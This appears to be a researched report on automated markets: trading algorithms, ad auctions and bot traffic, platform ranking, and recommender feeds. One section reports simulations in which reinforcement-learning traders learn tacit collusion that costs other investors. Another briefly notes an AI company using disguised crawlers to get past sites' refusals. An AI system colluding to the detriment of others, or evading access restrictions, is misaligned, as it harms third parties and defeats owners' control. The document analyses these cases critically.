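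Citadel Securities itself decided in 2025 that it needed more people for some work. Esposito announced in a letter that the firm was starting a "high touch" share-trading business, the industry's term for having people handle the orders. The firm had already automated the cheap, routine trades and was now hiring a team to compete for clients who wanted more than a good price.

High-frequency traders help keep prices accurate. According to Aldridge's summary, Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan found in 2014 that these firms tended to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary errors. When American futures jump, for instance, the firms' trades quickly adjust the prices of related shares. Working out whether a drug company's new product will sell is a different task, which takes research and a willingness to hold the shares for months or years.

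On 6 May 2010, during the Flash Crash, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. High-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not start it, according to research that Aldridge cites. As prices fell, many firms' systems stopped trading automatically so that staff could work out what was happening, and buyers became scarce. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software then halted the main stock index futures contract for five seconds, after which its price steadied and began to recover. Five seconds is hardly long enough for a person to decide anything, so people had helped mainly by writing the rule for the pause in advance.

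### Algorithms that learn to hold back

A trading pause can stop a crash because falling prices are easy to detect. It would be harder to write a rule against the behaviour in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), which simulates a market where several traders have private information about an asset's value. If the traders compete, each one trades heavily on the information, so the price soon reflects it and nobody makes much money. Each of them earns more if they all hold back, but the price stays less accurate.

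Dou and colleagues had algorithms act as the traders. The algorithms used reinforcement learning, meaning they tried different actions and came to favour those that had worked. They earned more than competing traders would, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

This happened in two ways. Where prices carried little random noise and many other investors were insensitive to information, the algorithms learned to treat an unusual price move as a sign that somebody had traded too aggressively. They responded by trading aggressively for a while, which made it unprofitable to be the first to trade aggressively. In other conditions the cause was a flaw in learning that Dou and colleagues call "over-pruning bias". An algorithm might try aggressive trading, lose money through bad luck and stop trying it too soon. If all the algorithms make this mistake, they all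 profit from trading cautiously.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that the paper says there was none. This complaint about the word is fair, and it also points to a gap in the law. American antitrust law generally requires an agreement between competitors, so regulators might have little to prosecute even if other investors lost as much as they would to a real conspiracy. So far the result comes from simulations, which don't show that trading algorithms behave this way on real exchanges.

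Firm evidence of language models placing orders on stock exchanges is harder to find. Aldridge describes AI agents that search for, negotiate over and pay for goods and services, which is closer to shopping than to trading shares. A language model would also be far too slow for the races in London, where 10 microseconds often separated winner from loser. Even an answer in a tenth of a second would take 10,000 times as long. A language model could more plausibly help choose which shares to own, a decision that people still mostly make.

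### Who profits

Jane Street, a New York trading firm with 3,500 employees, took in $39.6 billion of trading revenue in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026). That was a Wall Street record, 11% more than JPMorgan Chase and about $11 million per employee. The firm lost roughly $15 billion in July 2026, partly through a stake in a hedge fund that had bet on AI companies. Its revenue for the year had still passed $40 billion by mid-August, according to *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026).

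Citadel Securities took in $12.2 billion in 2025 (Bloomberg, *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul*, 2026) and more than $15 billion in the first nine months of 2026 (星島日報, *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元*, 2026). Almost half of the 2026 total came in the second quarter, when turbulent markets helped it to a record $7.3 billion (Hedgeweek, *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue*).

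The two firms' combined revenue in 2025 was about ten times the $5 billion that Aquilina and colleagues estimated for all latency races in the world's stock markets. The comparison is loose because the firms also trade bonds and other assets, and Jane Street's total includes gains on long-term investments such as its stake in Anthropic. But it suggests that winning races brings in only a small part of their revenue.

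Brokers also earn money from these trades, because market makers pay them to send customers' orders to them. These payments came to about $4.4 billion in 2025, according to figures in Investment Executive, including $3 billion for orders in options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share later at a set price. The payments help brokers offer trading without commission, so a small investor may pay no visible charge while several companies earn money from the order.

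Aquilina and colleagues point out that the firms making billions from the speed race have good reason to keep things as they are. Kulveit and colleagues similarly worry that companies will spend part of their gains from automation on influencing the rules. In June 2026 the SEC proposed scrapping the 2005 best-price rule, which would be among the biggest changes to American share trading in two decades, according to Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026). On 17 August, the last day for comments, Citadel Securities urged the agency to reconsider. The rule may well protect investors, but Citadel Securities, which trades nearly a quarter of US shares, also has a lot of money at stake in the decision.

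## Automated advertising and bot traffic, 2009 to 2026

Websites sell much of their advertising space through automated exchanges, in auctions that finish while the page is still loading. The highest bid received in time wins, so advertisers' software doesn't have to compete over microseconds as share-trading software does.

Real-time bidding, which began around 2009, let advertisers bid separately for each impression, meaning one showing of one advert to one visitor. Before that, they mostly bought space in bulk on sites they had picked.

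### An auction in a tenth of a second

Suppose a woman opens a newspaper article on her phone.

1. The page has an empty space for an advert. Code on the page alerts a supply-side platform, the software that sells space for publishers.
2. That platform sends a bid request to several demand-side platforms, which buy space for advertisers. The request describes the page, the phone and her rough location, and often includes an identifier linked to her earlier browsing.
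3. Each demand-side platform estimates how likely she is to click or buy, checks its advertisers' budgets and sends back a bid.
4. The exchange picks a winner, and her phone displays the advert.

The bidding takes about a tenth of a second. The advertiser's staff set the budget and described the audience they wanted, perhaps weeks earlier, but nobody looks at this particular sale.

Exchanges mostly started with second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays what the runner-up bid. Suppose a shoe shop bids $6 per thousand impressions, a bank $4 and a games company $3. The shop wins and pays the bank's rate, which is 0.4 cents for a single impression. The shop may as well bid exactly what the impression is worth to it. Bidding less wouldn't lower the price if it won and could lose it an impression it would have bought for less than its value, while bidding more could make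 it pay more than the impression is worth.

By about 2019 most exchanges had switched to first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid. If the shop still bids $6 for something worth $6, it gains nothing by winning, so it has to guess how low it can go. With some invented chances of winning, its choices look like this:

| Bid | Chance of winning | Gain if it wins | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
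| $6.00 | 95% | $0 | $0 |
| $5.00 | 80% | $1.00 | $0.80 |
| $4.20 | 60% | $1.80 | $1.08 |
| $3.50 | 35% | $2.50 | $0.88 |

The best of these bids is $4.20. But the bank and the games company have software doing the same calculation about the shop, so the chances of winning keep changing. Much of the work of buying an advert now consists of programs predicting each other's bids.

### Where a dollar goes

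The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), which represents American companies that buy advertising, has tried several times to find out what its members get for their money. Its 2017 study found that about 58 cents of each dollar reached publishers, according to MediaPost.

Sixty-seven companies wanted to take part in ANA's *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023), but only 21 overcame the legal and other obstacles to obtaining records of their own adverts. Those 21 had spent $123 million on about 35 billion impressions. The average campaign ran on 44,000 websites, far more than anyone could check by hand. ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) repeated the study with 66 advertisers, who spent $160 million on 20.9 billion impressions in the first quarter of 2026.

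| What happened to each dollar | 2023 study | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for buying and selling platforms and data | 29¢ | 25.9¢ |
| Adverts that were not viewable | 9.5¢ | 13.3¢ |
| Adverts that nobody could check for viewability | 15¢ | 16.2¢ |
| Bots and other invalid traffic | 0.5¢ | 0.2¢ |
| Pages made only to carry adverts | 10¢ | 1.1¢ |
| Everything else, which ANA counts as good impressions | 36¢ | 43.3¢ |

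The last figure rose to a record 45.1 cents in the second quarter of 2026, according to ANA (2026). Even this money didn't necessarily buy anyone's attention, because an ordinary advert counts as viewable if half of its pixels are on the screen for one second.

The figures exclude advertising agencies' fees and spending on search engines and social networks, where most online advertising money goes. The companies volunteered to take part and probably watch their spending more closely than most. ANA's members pay the fees in the first row, so the association has a reason to look hard for waste.

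### Pages made for the bidding software

The biggest change in the table is the fall in spending on "made-for-advertising" sites. These sites have few regular readers and get most of their visitors by buying cheap clickbait adverts elsewhere. If a site pays 2 cents to attract a visitor and shows that person 30 adverts at $1 per thousand, it takes in 3 cents and makes a profit of 1 cent. It can make more by fitting more adverts on the page or reloading them while the visitor scrolls.

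The bidding software tended to choose these sites because they had good viewability scores, little detectable fraud and prices 25% below those of other sites. But Jounce Media, an advertising research firm quoted by ANA, estimated that their adverts were at least 50% less likely than average to be credited with a sale. Jounce also found that many of the sites hid adverts from visitors who typed in the address directly, as a suspicious advertiser might, but showed everyone else a page full of them.

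This is close to what Christiano described in 2019. Viewability was an easily measured stand-in for persuading customers, and some publishers built their businesses around scoring well on it. Made-for-advertising sites grew from about 5% of web advertising auctions in early 2020 to nearly 30% in mid-2023. In the 2023 study, they accounted for 21% of impressions and 15% of ad spending. All 21 advertisers had paid for ads on these sites, and one had put 42% of its spending there.

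Spending on these sites fell quickly after ANA published its first findings in June 2023. Buying agencies and software companies started blocking the sites, which received only 0.39% of spending by late 2025, according to ANA (2025). Part of the fall comes from advertisers moving to internet-connected television, which has no sites of this kind and received almost half of the money in early 2026. But even if all of the 1.1 cents in the table came out of spending on web pages, it would be less than 3% of that spending.

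The rise from 0.39% to 1.1% could be the start of another round. ANA links the problem to "AI slop", cheap machine-written pages that anyone can mass-produce. One site it identified as AI-generated had a respectable-sounding name, Herald Weekly. So far, though, the record looks better than Christiano's pattern, in which corrections get slower and slower. Advertisers removed most of the waste in about two years, because they were losing money and could stop paying as soon as they knew where the money went.

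Companies that don't check whether their ads run on these sites may still be paying for them. When ANA surveyed its members in autumn 2023, after months of press coverage, 46% said either that they weren't tracking these sites and had no plans to, or that they didn't know. In the second quarter of 2026, the better-performing half of ANA's benchmark group turned 52.3% of their spending into good impressions, compared with 31.1% for the other half.

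### Bots that pose as readers

Made-for-advertising sites usually show ads to real people, whereas outright fraud relies on fake visitors. A fraudster might use software to open pages on their own site, sometimes by hijacking other people's computers, and charge advertisers for impressions no human saw.

In the 2023 study, invalid traffic made up 0.78% of impressions and cost the advertisers just under $1 million, even after publishers, both kinds of platform and specialist verification firms had tried to filter it out. In a poll of 29 advertisers, the typical rate was closer to 2%. ANA's latest figure for invalid traffic is 0.1% of spending.

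Fraud on this scale is a minor cost, but the numbers only include detected bots. Bots that pass for people are counted as human traffic. Verification firms also sell the filters, so a low rate of fraud after filtering is good publicity for them.

### How much of the web's traffic is automated

Most bots aren't trying to defraud anyone. The main kinds want quite different things from a site:

| Visitor | What it does | What the site may get in return |
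|---|---|---|
| Search crawler | Copies pages into a search index | Visitors from search results |
| AI training crawler | Collects text to train AI models | Nothing, unless it has a licensing deal |
| AI agent | Opens pages to answer a user's question or carry out a task | A mention or a sale |
| Fraud bot | Loads adverts while posing as a reader | Stolen advertising money, if the owner is involved |

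The widely quoted estimates of bot traffic include all of these, along with price scrapers, security scanners and password-stealing bots. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) puts automated traffic at more than 53% of the total in 2025, up from 51% the year before. In June 2026 the chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that sits between many websites and their visitors, announced that bots had reached 57.4% and overtaken people (PPC Land, 2026).

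According to Cloudflare data in TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), bots made 35.5% of web requests in the third quarter of 2026. Cloudflare's other figure is higher because it counts only requests for HTML, the basic file of a web page. If ten people and ten bots each open a page with 30 images, the people's browsers fetch the page and all the images, which takes 310 requests. If the bots fetch only the HTML, they make 10 requests, which is half of the HTML requests but about 3% of all requests.

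The "overtaking" was also less sudden than it sounded. People already made only 43.5% of HTML requests in 2025, according to Cloudflare figures reported by PPC Land. Non-AI bots made 47.9%, Google's crawler, Googlebot, made 4.5%, and other AI bots made 4.2%. Bots' share of all requests, not just those for HTML, grew from 30.1% to 35.5% in a year. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) comes close to describing the whole bot majority as AI agents, which would be misleading. Akamai (2025), a competitor, reported that AI bot traffic had grown 300% in a year but still made up only about 1% of the bot traffic on its network.

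All three companies sell tools for controlling bots, so alarming numbers help their business. Their data also come from their customers, who may have bought protection because they already had a bot problem. Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, points out the same conflict of interest and adds that the Imperva and Cloudflare percentages can't be compared, since Imperva includes requests that programs send directly to other programs.

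Measurements from organizations that aren't selling a product tend to cover single sites. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* cites one from the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, which found that AI bots made about 35% of page views but more than 65% of the requests that used the most computing resources, because they often opened obscure pages that its nearby servers hadn't stored. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) examined a non-profit that publishes water-quality data for New York State. Its site had 150,000 page hits from around the world in 20 days, and the researchers estimated that 80 to 95% came from AI bots and crawlers. The estimate is partly a guess, but so much worldwide traffic to a site about New York's water is hard to explain otherwise.

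Machines therefore make more than half of the web's page requests, while detected bots account for under 1% of what ANA's advertisers pay for. These findings are compatible because most crawlers don't need to load adverts, and many identify themselves, so advertisers can avoid paying for their visits.

### Agents that browse and shop

AI agents are harder to sort into customers and machines. If someone asks a chatbot to find running shoes for under $100, it may open dozens of pages to answer. A browsing agent can also click through a shop's website and fill in forms as a person would. Cloudflare now has a separate category for bots that complete a checkout for their users. Cloudflare (2025) reported that crawling in response to users' requests grew more than 15-fold in 2025, though this figure doesn't measure how much bots buy.

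A newspaper that earns its money from adverts has less reason to welcome an AI agent than a shop that can sell to one, and publishers were already losing visits to AI summaries. Websites traditionally refuse bots with robots.txt, a text file that lists the pages they should not visit. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that in late summer 2025, 10.6% of the top million websites and 25.2% of the top thousand used the file to ask OpenAI's training crawler to stay off the whole site. Crawlers can ignore these requests, however, and Cloudflare reported in August 2025 that the AI search company Perplexity had used disguised crawlers to reach sites that had refused its declared one.

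Companies like Cloudflare can block a bot or charge its operator. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has been testing a system that lets sites charge for each page a crawler fetches. A year later, it began experimenting with paying publishers when their work appears in an AI's answer, rather than for each page fetched, because the number of pages fetched is a poor measure of their value.

In July 2026 Cloudflare announced that, from 15 September, new customers' sites would by default block agents and training crawlers on any page with adverts. Lee and Becker explain in *Your site, your rules* that an advert implies the owner wanted a human to see the page. Googlebot collects pages for both search and AI, so customers who refused AI training would also have blocked Googlebot and risked disappearing from Google's search results. On 15 September, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced an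 arrangement with Apple, Google and Microsoft that lets sites refuse training and stay in search results. Southern's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (2026) reports that Google and Apple honoured these refusals, but Microsoft had yet to add support for them through robots.txt.

This gave website owners more control, but largely through the settings of one company, Cloudflare. More than 20% of the web uses Cloudflare, so its choice of default affects many owners who will never change it.

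### Is this an economy without people?

Parts of the advertising trade can run with no human involved. One program writes a page, another simulates a human reader visiting it, and two more set the price of the advert.

Advertising money still comes from companies that expect people to buy things. Bots don't buy anything, so an advertiser who pays to reach one loses the money and has a strong reason to stop. The ad auction also depends on human spending, because bidding software offers more for visitors who seem likely to buy. People with little money therefore attract lower bids, and sites that serve them earn less. This is a direct form of the implicit influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. People influence the system as customers, in proportion to what they can spend, but have no say in how it treats them.

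Shopping agents don't break this link by themselves. If an agent buys shoes with its user's money because the user wanted shoes, a person is still the customer. But the user loses some influence if the agent picks the brand, and more if sellers can secretly pay to affect the choice.

Stronger evidence would be advertisers who knowingly kept paying to reach machines and profited from it without selling more to people, even indirectly. This might happen if companies' software did most of the buying, from other companies' software, to supply businesses with few human customers. Advertising budgets would then keep growing while household spending shrank as a share of the economy. A high bot count can't show this, because it includes crawlers that read pages without buying anything.

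## Sellers, publishers and creators under ranking algorithms, 2011 to 2026

A website can earn money from adverts only if people find it, and many people find websites through Google. In February 2011 Google changed how it ranked pages, in an update known as Panda, to push down sites that copied other pages or were of little use. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) reported that the change noticeably affected 11.8% of searches. Panda chiefly targeted "content farms" such as Demand Media's eHow, which existed largely to catch search traffic, according to eWeek's *Google Panda Search Upgrade Goes International*.

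Google made the Panda update to correct for content farms, which had learned to score well with its ranking software, much as made-for-advertising sites later learned to score well on viewability. By April, Google (2011) was reporting better results for searchers and more traffic for many good publishers. But the update also hit sites of all sizes that were not content farms, according to Search Engine Land's *Lookback*. Wikipedia's *Google Panda* records many complaints from site owners that copies of their pages now ranked above the originals.

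In *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (2011), Google told publishers to concentrate on their readers instead of trying to guess its ranking signals. Google had a good reason to keep the signals vague, since content farms would have exploited a published formula. But an honest site wrongly demoted by the Panda update couldn't find out why.

### What a lower rank costs

A search engine keeps an index of web pages. When someone types a query, it scores the matching pages on many signals, such as their wording and the links to them from other sites, and lists them by score. A marketplace like Amazon ranks products similarly, but gives more weight to factors like price and delivery. One page can rise only if others fall, so every visitor a site lost to Google's Panda update could have gone to a competitor, perhaps a better one.

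Suppose a toy shop gets all its customers from one search phrase, which people type 20,000 times a month. About 3% of visitors buy something, and the shop makes $20 on each order before paying $1,200 a month in fixed costs. With invented click rates, its profit depends on its position like this:

| Position in results | Searchers who click | Visits | Orders | Monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
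| 1st | 25% | 5,000 | 150 | $1,800 |
| 3rd | 10% | 2,000 | 60 | $0 |
| 8th | 2% | 400 | 12 | −$960 |

Falling from first place to third wipes out the shop's profit, even though its toys and prices haven't changed. The shop could buy an advert above the results. At 50 cents a click, each extra order would cost it about $16.67, leaving $3.33 of the $20. Recovering all 90 lost orders this way would bring in $300 a month for the shop and $1,500 for the search company.

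### How Amazon's Buy Box works

Several sellers often offer the same item on one Amazon product page, and Amazon's software picks which offer goes with the "Add to Cart" and "Buy Now" buttons. Amazon calls the chosen offer the featured offer, though many people still use its old name, the Buy Box. Nearly 98% of Amazon purchases go through it, according to figures from a government lawsuit reported by GeekWire.

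Amazon's *Become the Featured Offer* lists price, availability, delivery speed and customer service among the factors the software uses to choose the featured offer. A listing may have no featured offer because the seller is new, has run out of stock or charges too much, according to Amazon's *Maximize your sales potential with the Featured Offer (formerly the Buy Box)*.

A seller can also lose the Buy Box because of a price on another website. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, and a group of states sued Amazon over this in September 2023. The FTC (2023) alleges that an Amazon algorithm disqualifies an offer if it finds the same product even a penny cheaper at one of the online stores it monitors. Amazon tells the seller the lower price but not where it found it. If no offer qualifies, the Buy Box disappears, and Amazon may also move the product down in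 search results, hide its price there and refuse to advertise it.

Suppose an item costs a seller $8 to make, and Amazon's fees are another $8. The seller charges $20 on Amazon and makes $4. On its own website, where selling costs only $2, it could charge $14 and make the same $4. But if Amazon detects the $14 price, the seller loses the Buy Box and most of its Amazon sales. Charging $14 on Amazon too would lose $2 per item, so the safest choice is to charge $20 everywhere. A rival marketplace with lower fees then can't attract shoppers with lower prices, which is the FTC's main complaint. A seller named Gregorich told Daily Maverick (2023) that he could afford to charge less on competing sites but kept his prices the same, partly because of Amazon's policies.

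Amazon says its pricing rules are about customer trust, which is reasonable because a shopper who pays $20 and then sees the item elsewhere for $14 may feel cheated. The case depends on how sellers respond. The rule helps shoppers if sellers cut their Amazon prices, but if they raise their prices elsewhere instead, even shoppers who avoid Amazon pay more. The FTC cites a 2017 internal memo in which Amazon staff observed that losing the Buy Box had not led sellers to lower their prices.

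Until March 2019, Amazon's standard American contract barred sellers from charging less elsewhere. Amazon had dropped this clause in Europe in 2013, after competition authorities began investigating, and dropped it in the US three months after a senator complained to regulators. According to the FTC, Amazon wrote in an internal document weeks later that its expectations of sellers had not changed and that it would use the algorithm to enforce them. If the FTC is right, Amazon replaced a written rule with one that sellers had to infer from lost sales.

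### The case against Amazon

In 2024, a judge let most of the FTC's case against Amazon go ahead but dismissed a few of the states' claims (Fortune, 2024). The court later moved the trial from October 2026 to February 2027 (MLex, *Amazon loses bid to keep October 2026 trial date*), and then to 29 March 2027. That date is in dispute because Amazon also faces a trial in California that may start late (Law360, *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*).

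The FTC and the states claim that Amazon's pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year (Rhodes, 2026, *Price Fixing*). No court has tested that figure. In April 2026 a California judge refused to decide California's similar case in Amazon's favour before trial (PYMNTS, 2026). But in August a California judge refused to order Amazon to stop its alleged price-fixing through major brands, because the state hadn't shown that the practice was continuing (Law360, *Amazon Beats Calif. AG's 'Ill-Conceived' Injunction Bid*).

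### Does Amazon favour its own products?

Amazon sells its own goods alongside other sellers' goods, so it has a motive to rank its own offers higher. A high rank doesn't prove favouritism, because Amazon's offer may be cheaper or arrive sooner. Researchers therefore try to compare offers that differ only in who sells them.

Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) studied how Amazon ranked its own brands in search results that real shoppers had seen. For some search terms, Amazon's brands ranked higher than competing products with similar prices, ratings and delivery options, according to a summary of the study in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (Jürgensmeier and Skiera, 2023).

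Jürgensmeier and Skiera found almost no favouritism. They measured how visible products were across Amazon's German, French and British sites, using more than a million daily observations. For products with several sellers, they checked whether a product became more visible when Amazon rather than another seller held the Buy Box. Visibility increased in only one of eight samples, French bestsellers, by 4.9%. After they accounted for price, quality and similar factors, products from Amazon's own brand, Amazon Basics, were 46 to 50% less visible than close competitors.

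These results are compatible, because a brand can rank high for "batteries" and still be hard to find across the whole site. Jürgensmeier and Skiera also left out adverts and personalised results. Their adjustment for past sales may hide some favouritism too, since a product that Amazon has shown prominently will have sold more.

Their first test also takes Amazon's choice of Buy Box seller as given, but the Arizona Attorney General (2024) objects to that choice. Arizona alleges that the software often picks an offer from Amazon, or from a seller who pays for Amazon's delivery service, over a cheaper one that would arrive just as fast. The evidence that Amazon rigs ordinary search results is fairly weak, but that doesn't settle whether the Buy Box is fair.

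The dispute over sellers' prices on other channels extends beyond Amazon. Jürgensmeier and Skiera cite research from 2020 which found that online travel agencies ranked businesses lower if they charged less elsewhere.

### Guessing at the algorithm

Video creators and other people who earn a living on social media depend on rank even more directly, because most have no shop or website that customers would visit anyway. In The Markup's *The Precarious Life of Working for an Algorithm* (2021), the communication researcher Brooke Erin Duffy says that when Instagram stopped showing posts in order of time and let an algorithm choose them, ordinary users were annoyed, but people who earned a living on the platform lost income when nobody saw their posts.

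Creators respond by forming what researchers call "folk theories", or guesses about what the algorithm rewards. They have to plan their work around these guesses without ever learning whether the guesses are right, and a correct guess may be wrong a month later. Duffy calls this an added layer of labour, beyond pleasing audiences and advertisers.

Sellers do the same. In *No Featured Offer*, a thread on Amazon's European seller forum, a brand owner asks why a competitively priced product has no Buy Box. Another seller replies that it usually takes 90 days, "though it may have changed", and that none of them know how the algorithm works. In July 2026 Amazon dropped its separate eligibility check for sellers but did not change how it chooses which offer to feature (Amazon's *Updates to Featured Offer eligibility requirements*).

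It is harder to tell how much the guessing changes what people make, because nobody can see what they would have made otherwise. Creators also shaped their work to please editors and radio stations long before ranking algorithms existed. Duffy thinks the main difference is that someone at a newspaper or radio station could ask a person about a confusing audience figure.

### When the answer appears above the links

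Panda moved visitors from some websites to others. Google's AI Overviews, summaries that a language model writes at the top of the results, may lead fewer people to visit any website. They had 1.5 billion monthly users by July 2025, according to PPC Land.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 Google searches, and about 18% of these produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of the pages with a summary, compared with 15% of the pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

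Google objected that the study used a flawed method and an unrepresentative set of searches. Part of this criticism seems fair. Summaries appeared for 53% of searches with ten words or more but only 8% of searches with one or two words, so Pew was comparing different kinds of searches. Someone who asks a long, specific question may be less likely to click a link even without a summary. Pew also had to rerun the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, and some results may have changed by then.

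Even if the summaries caused the entire difference, their effect on total traffic would have been modest at the time. Every 1,000 searches without a summary would produce 150 clicks, and every 1,000 with one would produce about 90. With summaries on 18% of searches, the average would be about 139, which is 7% lower than with no summaries. If they appeared on half of all searches, it would be 20% lower. Losses would be above average for sites that mostly answer questions and below average for shops whose customers search for them by name.

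Publishers blame the summaries for falling traffic. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, sued Google over them in September 2025, and the European Commission opened a competition investigation that December. The publishers' complaint differs from that of a site that Panda pushed down, because Google still uses their work. Google needs publishers as a group to write the pages that the summaries draw on, but it no longer has to send them readers in return, so being needed no longer brings them the same income. Google would lose little if a single publisher withdrew its pages.

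### What the rules have changed

The EU has tried to make rankings more open and to restrict what large platforms may do with them. Since July 2020 its platform-to-business regulation has required marketplaces and search engines to disclose the main factors behind their rankings. Marketplaces must also give reasons when they suspend a seller. Neither has to reveal its algorithm, and a seller can't work out from a list of factors like Amazon's whether to cut the price by 50 cents or pay for faster delivery.

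The Digital Markets Act goes further and, since March 2024, has barred the largest platforms, including Google's search engine and Amazon's marketplace, from ranking their own products above similar ones from competitors or preventing sellers from charging less elsewhere. Jürgensmeier and Skiera note that a company that illegally favours its own products risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Britain's competition authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search in October 2025, which allows the authority to set rules for how Google ranks results and treats publishers.

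A competition settlement in December 2022 brought a more visible change for European sellers. Amazon promised to judge all sellers by the same criteria when it fills the Buy Box, and to show a second offer if it differs enough in price or delivery. A seller who narrowly loses the Buy Box now has some chance of a sale. American sellers have no equivalent. Knox (2026), who campaigns against Amazon's market power, reports in *Amazon’s Monopoly Problem Is Growing* that many of them think fees and policies have become worse since the FTC sued, and puts Amazon's share of sellers' revenue at about half.

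### Free to leave

Jack Nekhala had used Amazon since 2014 to sell a band that holds fitted sheets in place. About ten years later, Amazon removed him and his product for reasons that, by Knox's account, it never fully explained. A stranger then offered to get his account back for a fee, and knew details that only an Amazon employee could have seen. Courts later convicted some Amazon workers who had taken part in this kind of scheme. That sellers would pay bribes to return suggests they depended on the marketplace.

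Sellers can legally leave Amazon, and publishers can legally block Google. But the toy shop above would lose $1,200 a month if it left the search engine that brings all its customers, and it would have to survive until it found new customers. Shoppers are unlikely to leave Amazon before sellers do. Most of the consumers Jürgensmeier and Skiera surveyed believed that Amazon favours its own products, but most wouldn't shop there less because of it.

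Small manufacturers had similar problems before the internet. A supermarket chain could ruin a supplier by dropping its product, and chains sold their own brands alongside their suppliers'. But a supermarket couldn't easily know what its suppliers' goods cost in every other shop. According to the FTC, Amazon's staff estimated that they could detect a price change almost anywhere on the internet within hours for thousands of its most popular products. A supplier could also argue with the supermarket's buyer, whereas Amazon had more than 560,000 active sellers in the United States by early 2021, too many to negotiate with individually.

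Amazon needs sellers as a group, since they offered more than 80% of the different items on its site in 2020. A few are also large enough to matter on their own. The FTC alleges that Amazon put some of its biggest sellers in a special programme because it worried they might use their size to take customers elsewhere. Amazon already required many brands to keep their prices on other sites at least as high as on Amazon 95% of the time. It raised the requirement to 98% for its biggest sellers, who were best able to leave.

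## Recommender feeds and attention, 2012 to 2026

Creators who fall in the rankings can see the loss in their income. Viewers have more trouble telling how a ranking algorithm affects them, because they never see the feed they would otherwise have had. Researchers have built some of those alternative feeds and randomly assigned people to them, so the evidence about viewers is unusually good.

In early 2011 YouTube's engineers were using machine learning to get as many clicks as possible. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) gives the example of someone searching for footage of a fight, who might click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. The viewer would then try other videos, and the software counted every click as a success.

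On 15 March 2012 YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in its recommendations. Daily views fell by about 20%, but by May the average watch time was four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier. One creator told YouTube's engineering director that he could no longer pay his mortgage.

YouTube said at the time that longer viewing was a sign of happier viewers and gave its partners more chances to earn money. That makes sense for the fight fan, but watch time also counts the hours that people later wish they had spent asleep. Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside the company said watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos.

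### Ranking by predicted reactions

Most large social networks rank posts by predicting how each user will react to them. A simple version of the calculation is:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

The software estimates the probability of each reaction from past behaviour, and the company chooses a weight for each. In April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of reaction, including reposting, replying and lingering on a post for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*).

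Suppose a feed uses only likes and replies, and a like has a weight of 1. With invented probabilities, two posts might score like this:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply has weight 2 | Score if a reply has weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Insult aimed at a political party | 8% | 5% | 0.18 | 0.58 |

The photo ranks first when a reply has a weight of 2, and the insult ranks first when a reply has a weight of 10. They tie at a weight of 3. The company's setting changes the order even though the user's habits stay the same.

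Users' behaviour supplies the probabilities, so they constantly influence their feeds. But they have no say in the weights, and a furious reply raises a post's score as much as a friendly one.

### From rabbit holes to experiments

In 2011 the activist Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" for a feed that shows people only what they already agree with. Later that decade, many people came to believe YouTube led viewers down "rabbit holes" towards extreme videos. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites a 2020 audit that traced such paths through the channels YouTube recommended.

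An audit of this kind shows where recommendations could lead someone, but not how many people follow them. According to Milli and colleagues, later research found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links on other websites, so many may have been looking for this material anyway.

The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*) gave some users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months, while others kept the usual algorithm. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform.

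Figures in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, suggest that the group with chronological feeds spent about a fifth less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw 43% less uncivil content, but 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political knowledge, views on issues and dislike of the other party did not change significantly.

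*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes a more direct test of the filter bubble. Researchers reduced how much content 23,377 Facebook users saw from sources that shared the users' politics by about a third. The users saw more content from the other side and less incivility, but none of eight measures of their attitudes changed detectably. In another of the 2020 experiments, removing reshared posts cut the political news users saw by more than half. Their polarization did not change, but they knew less about the news.

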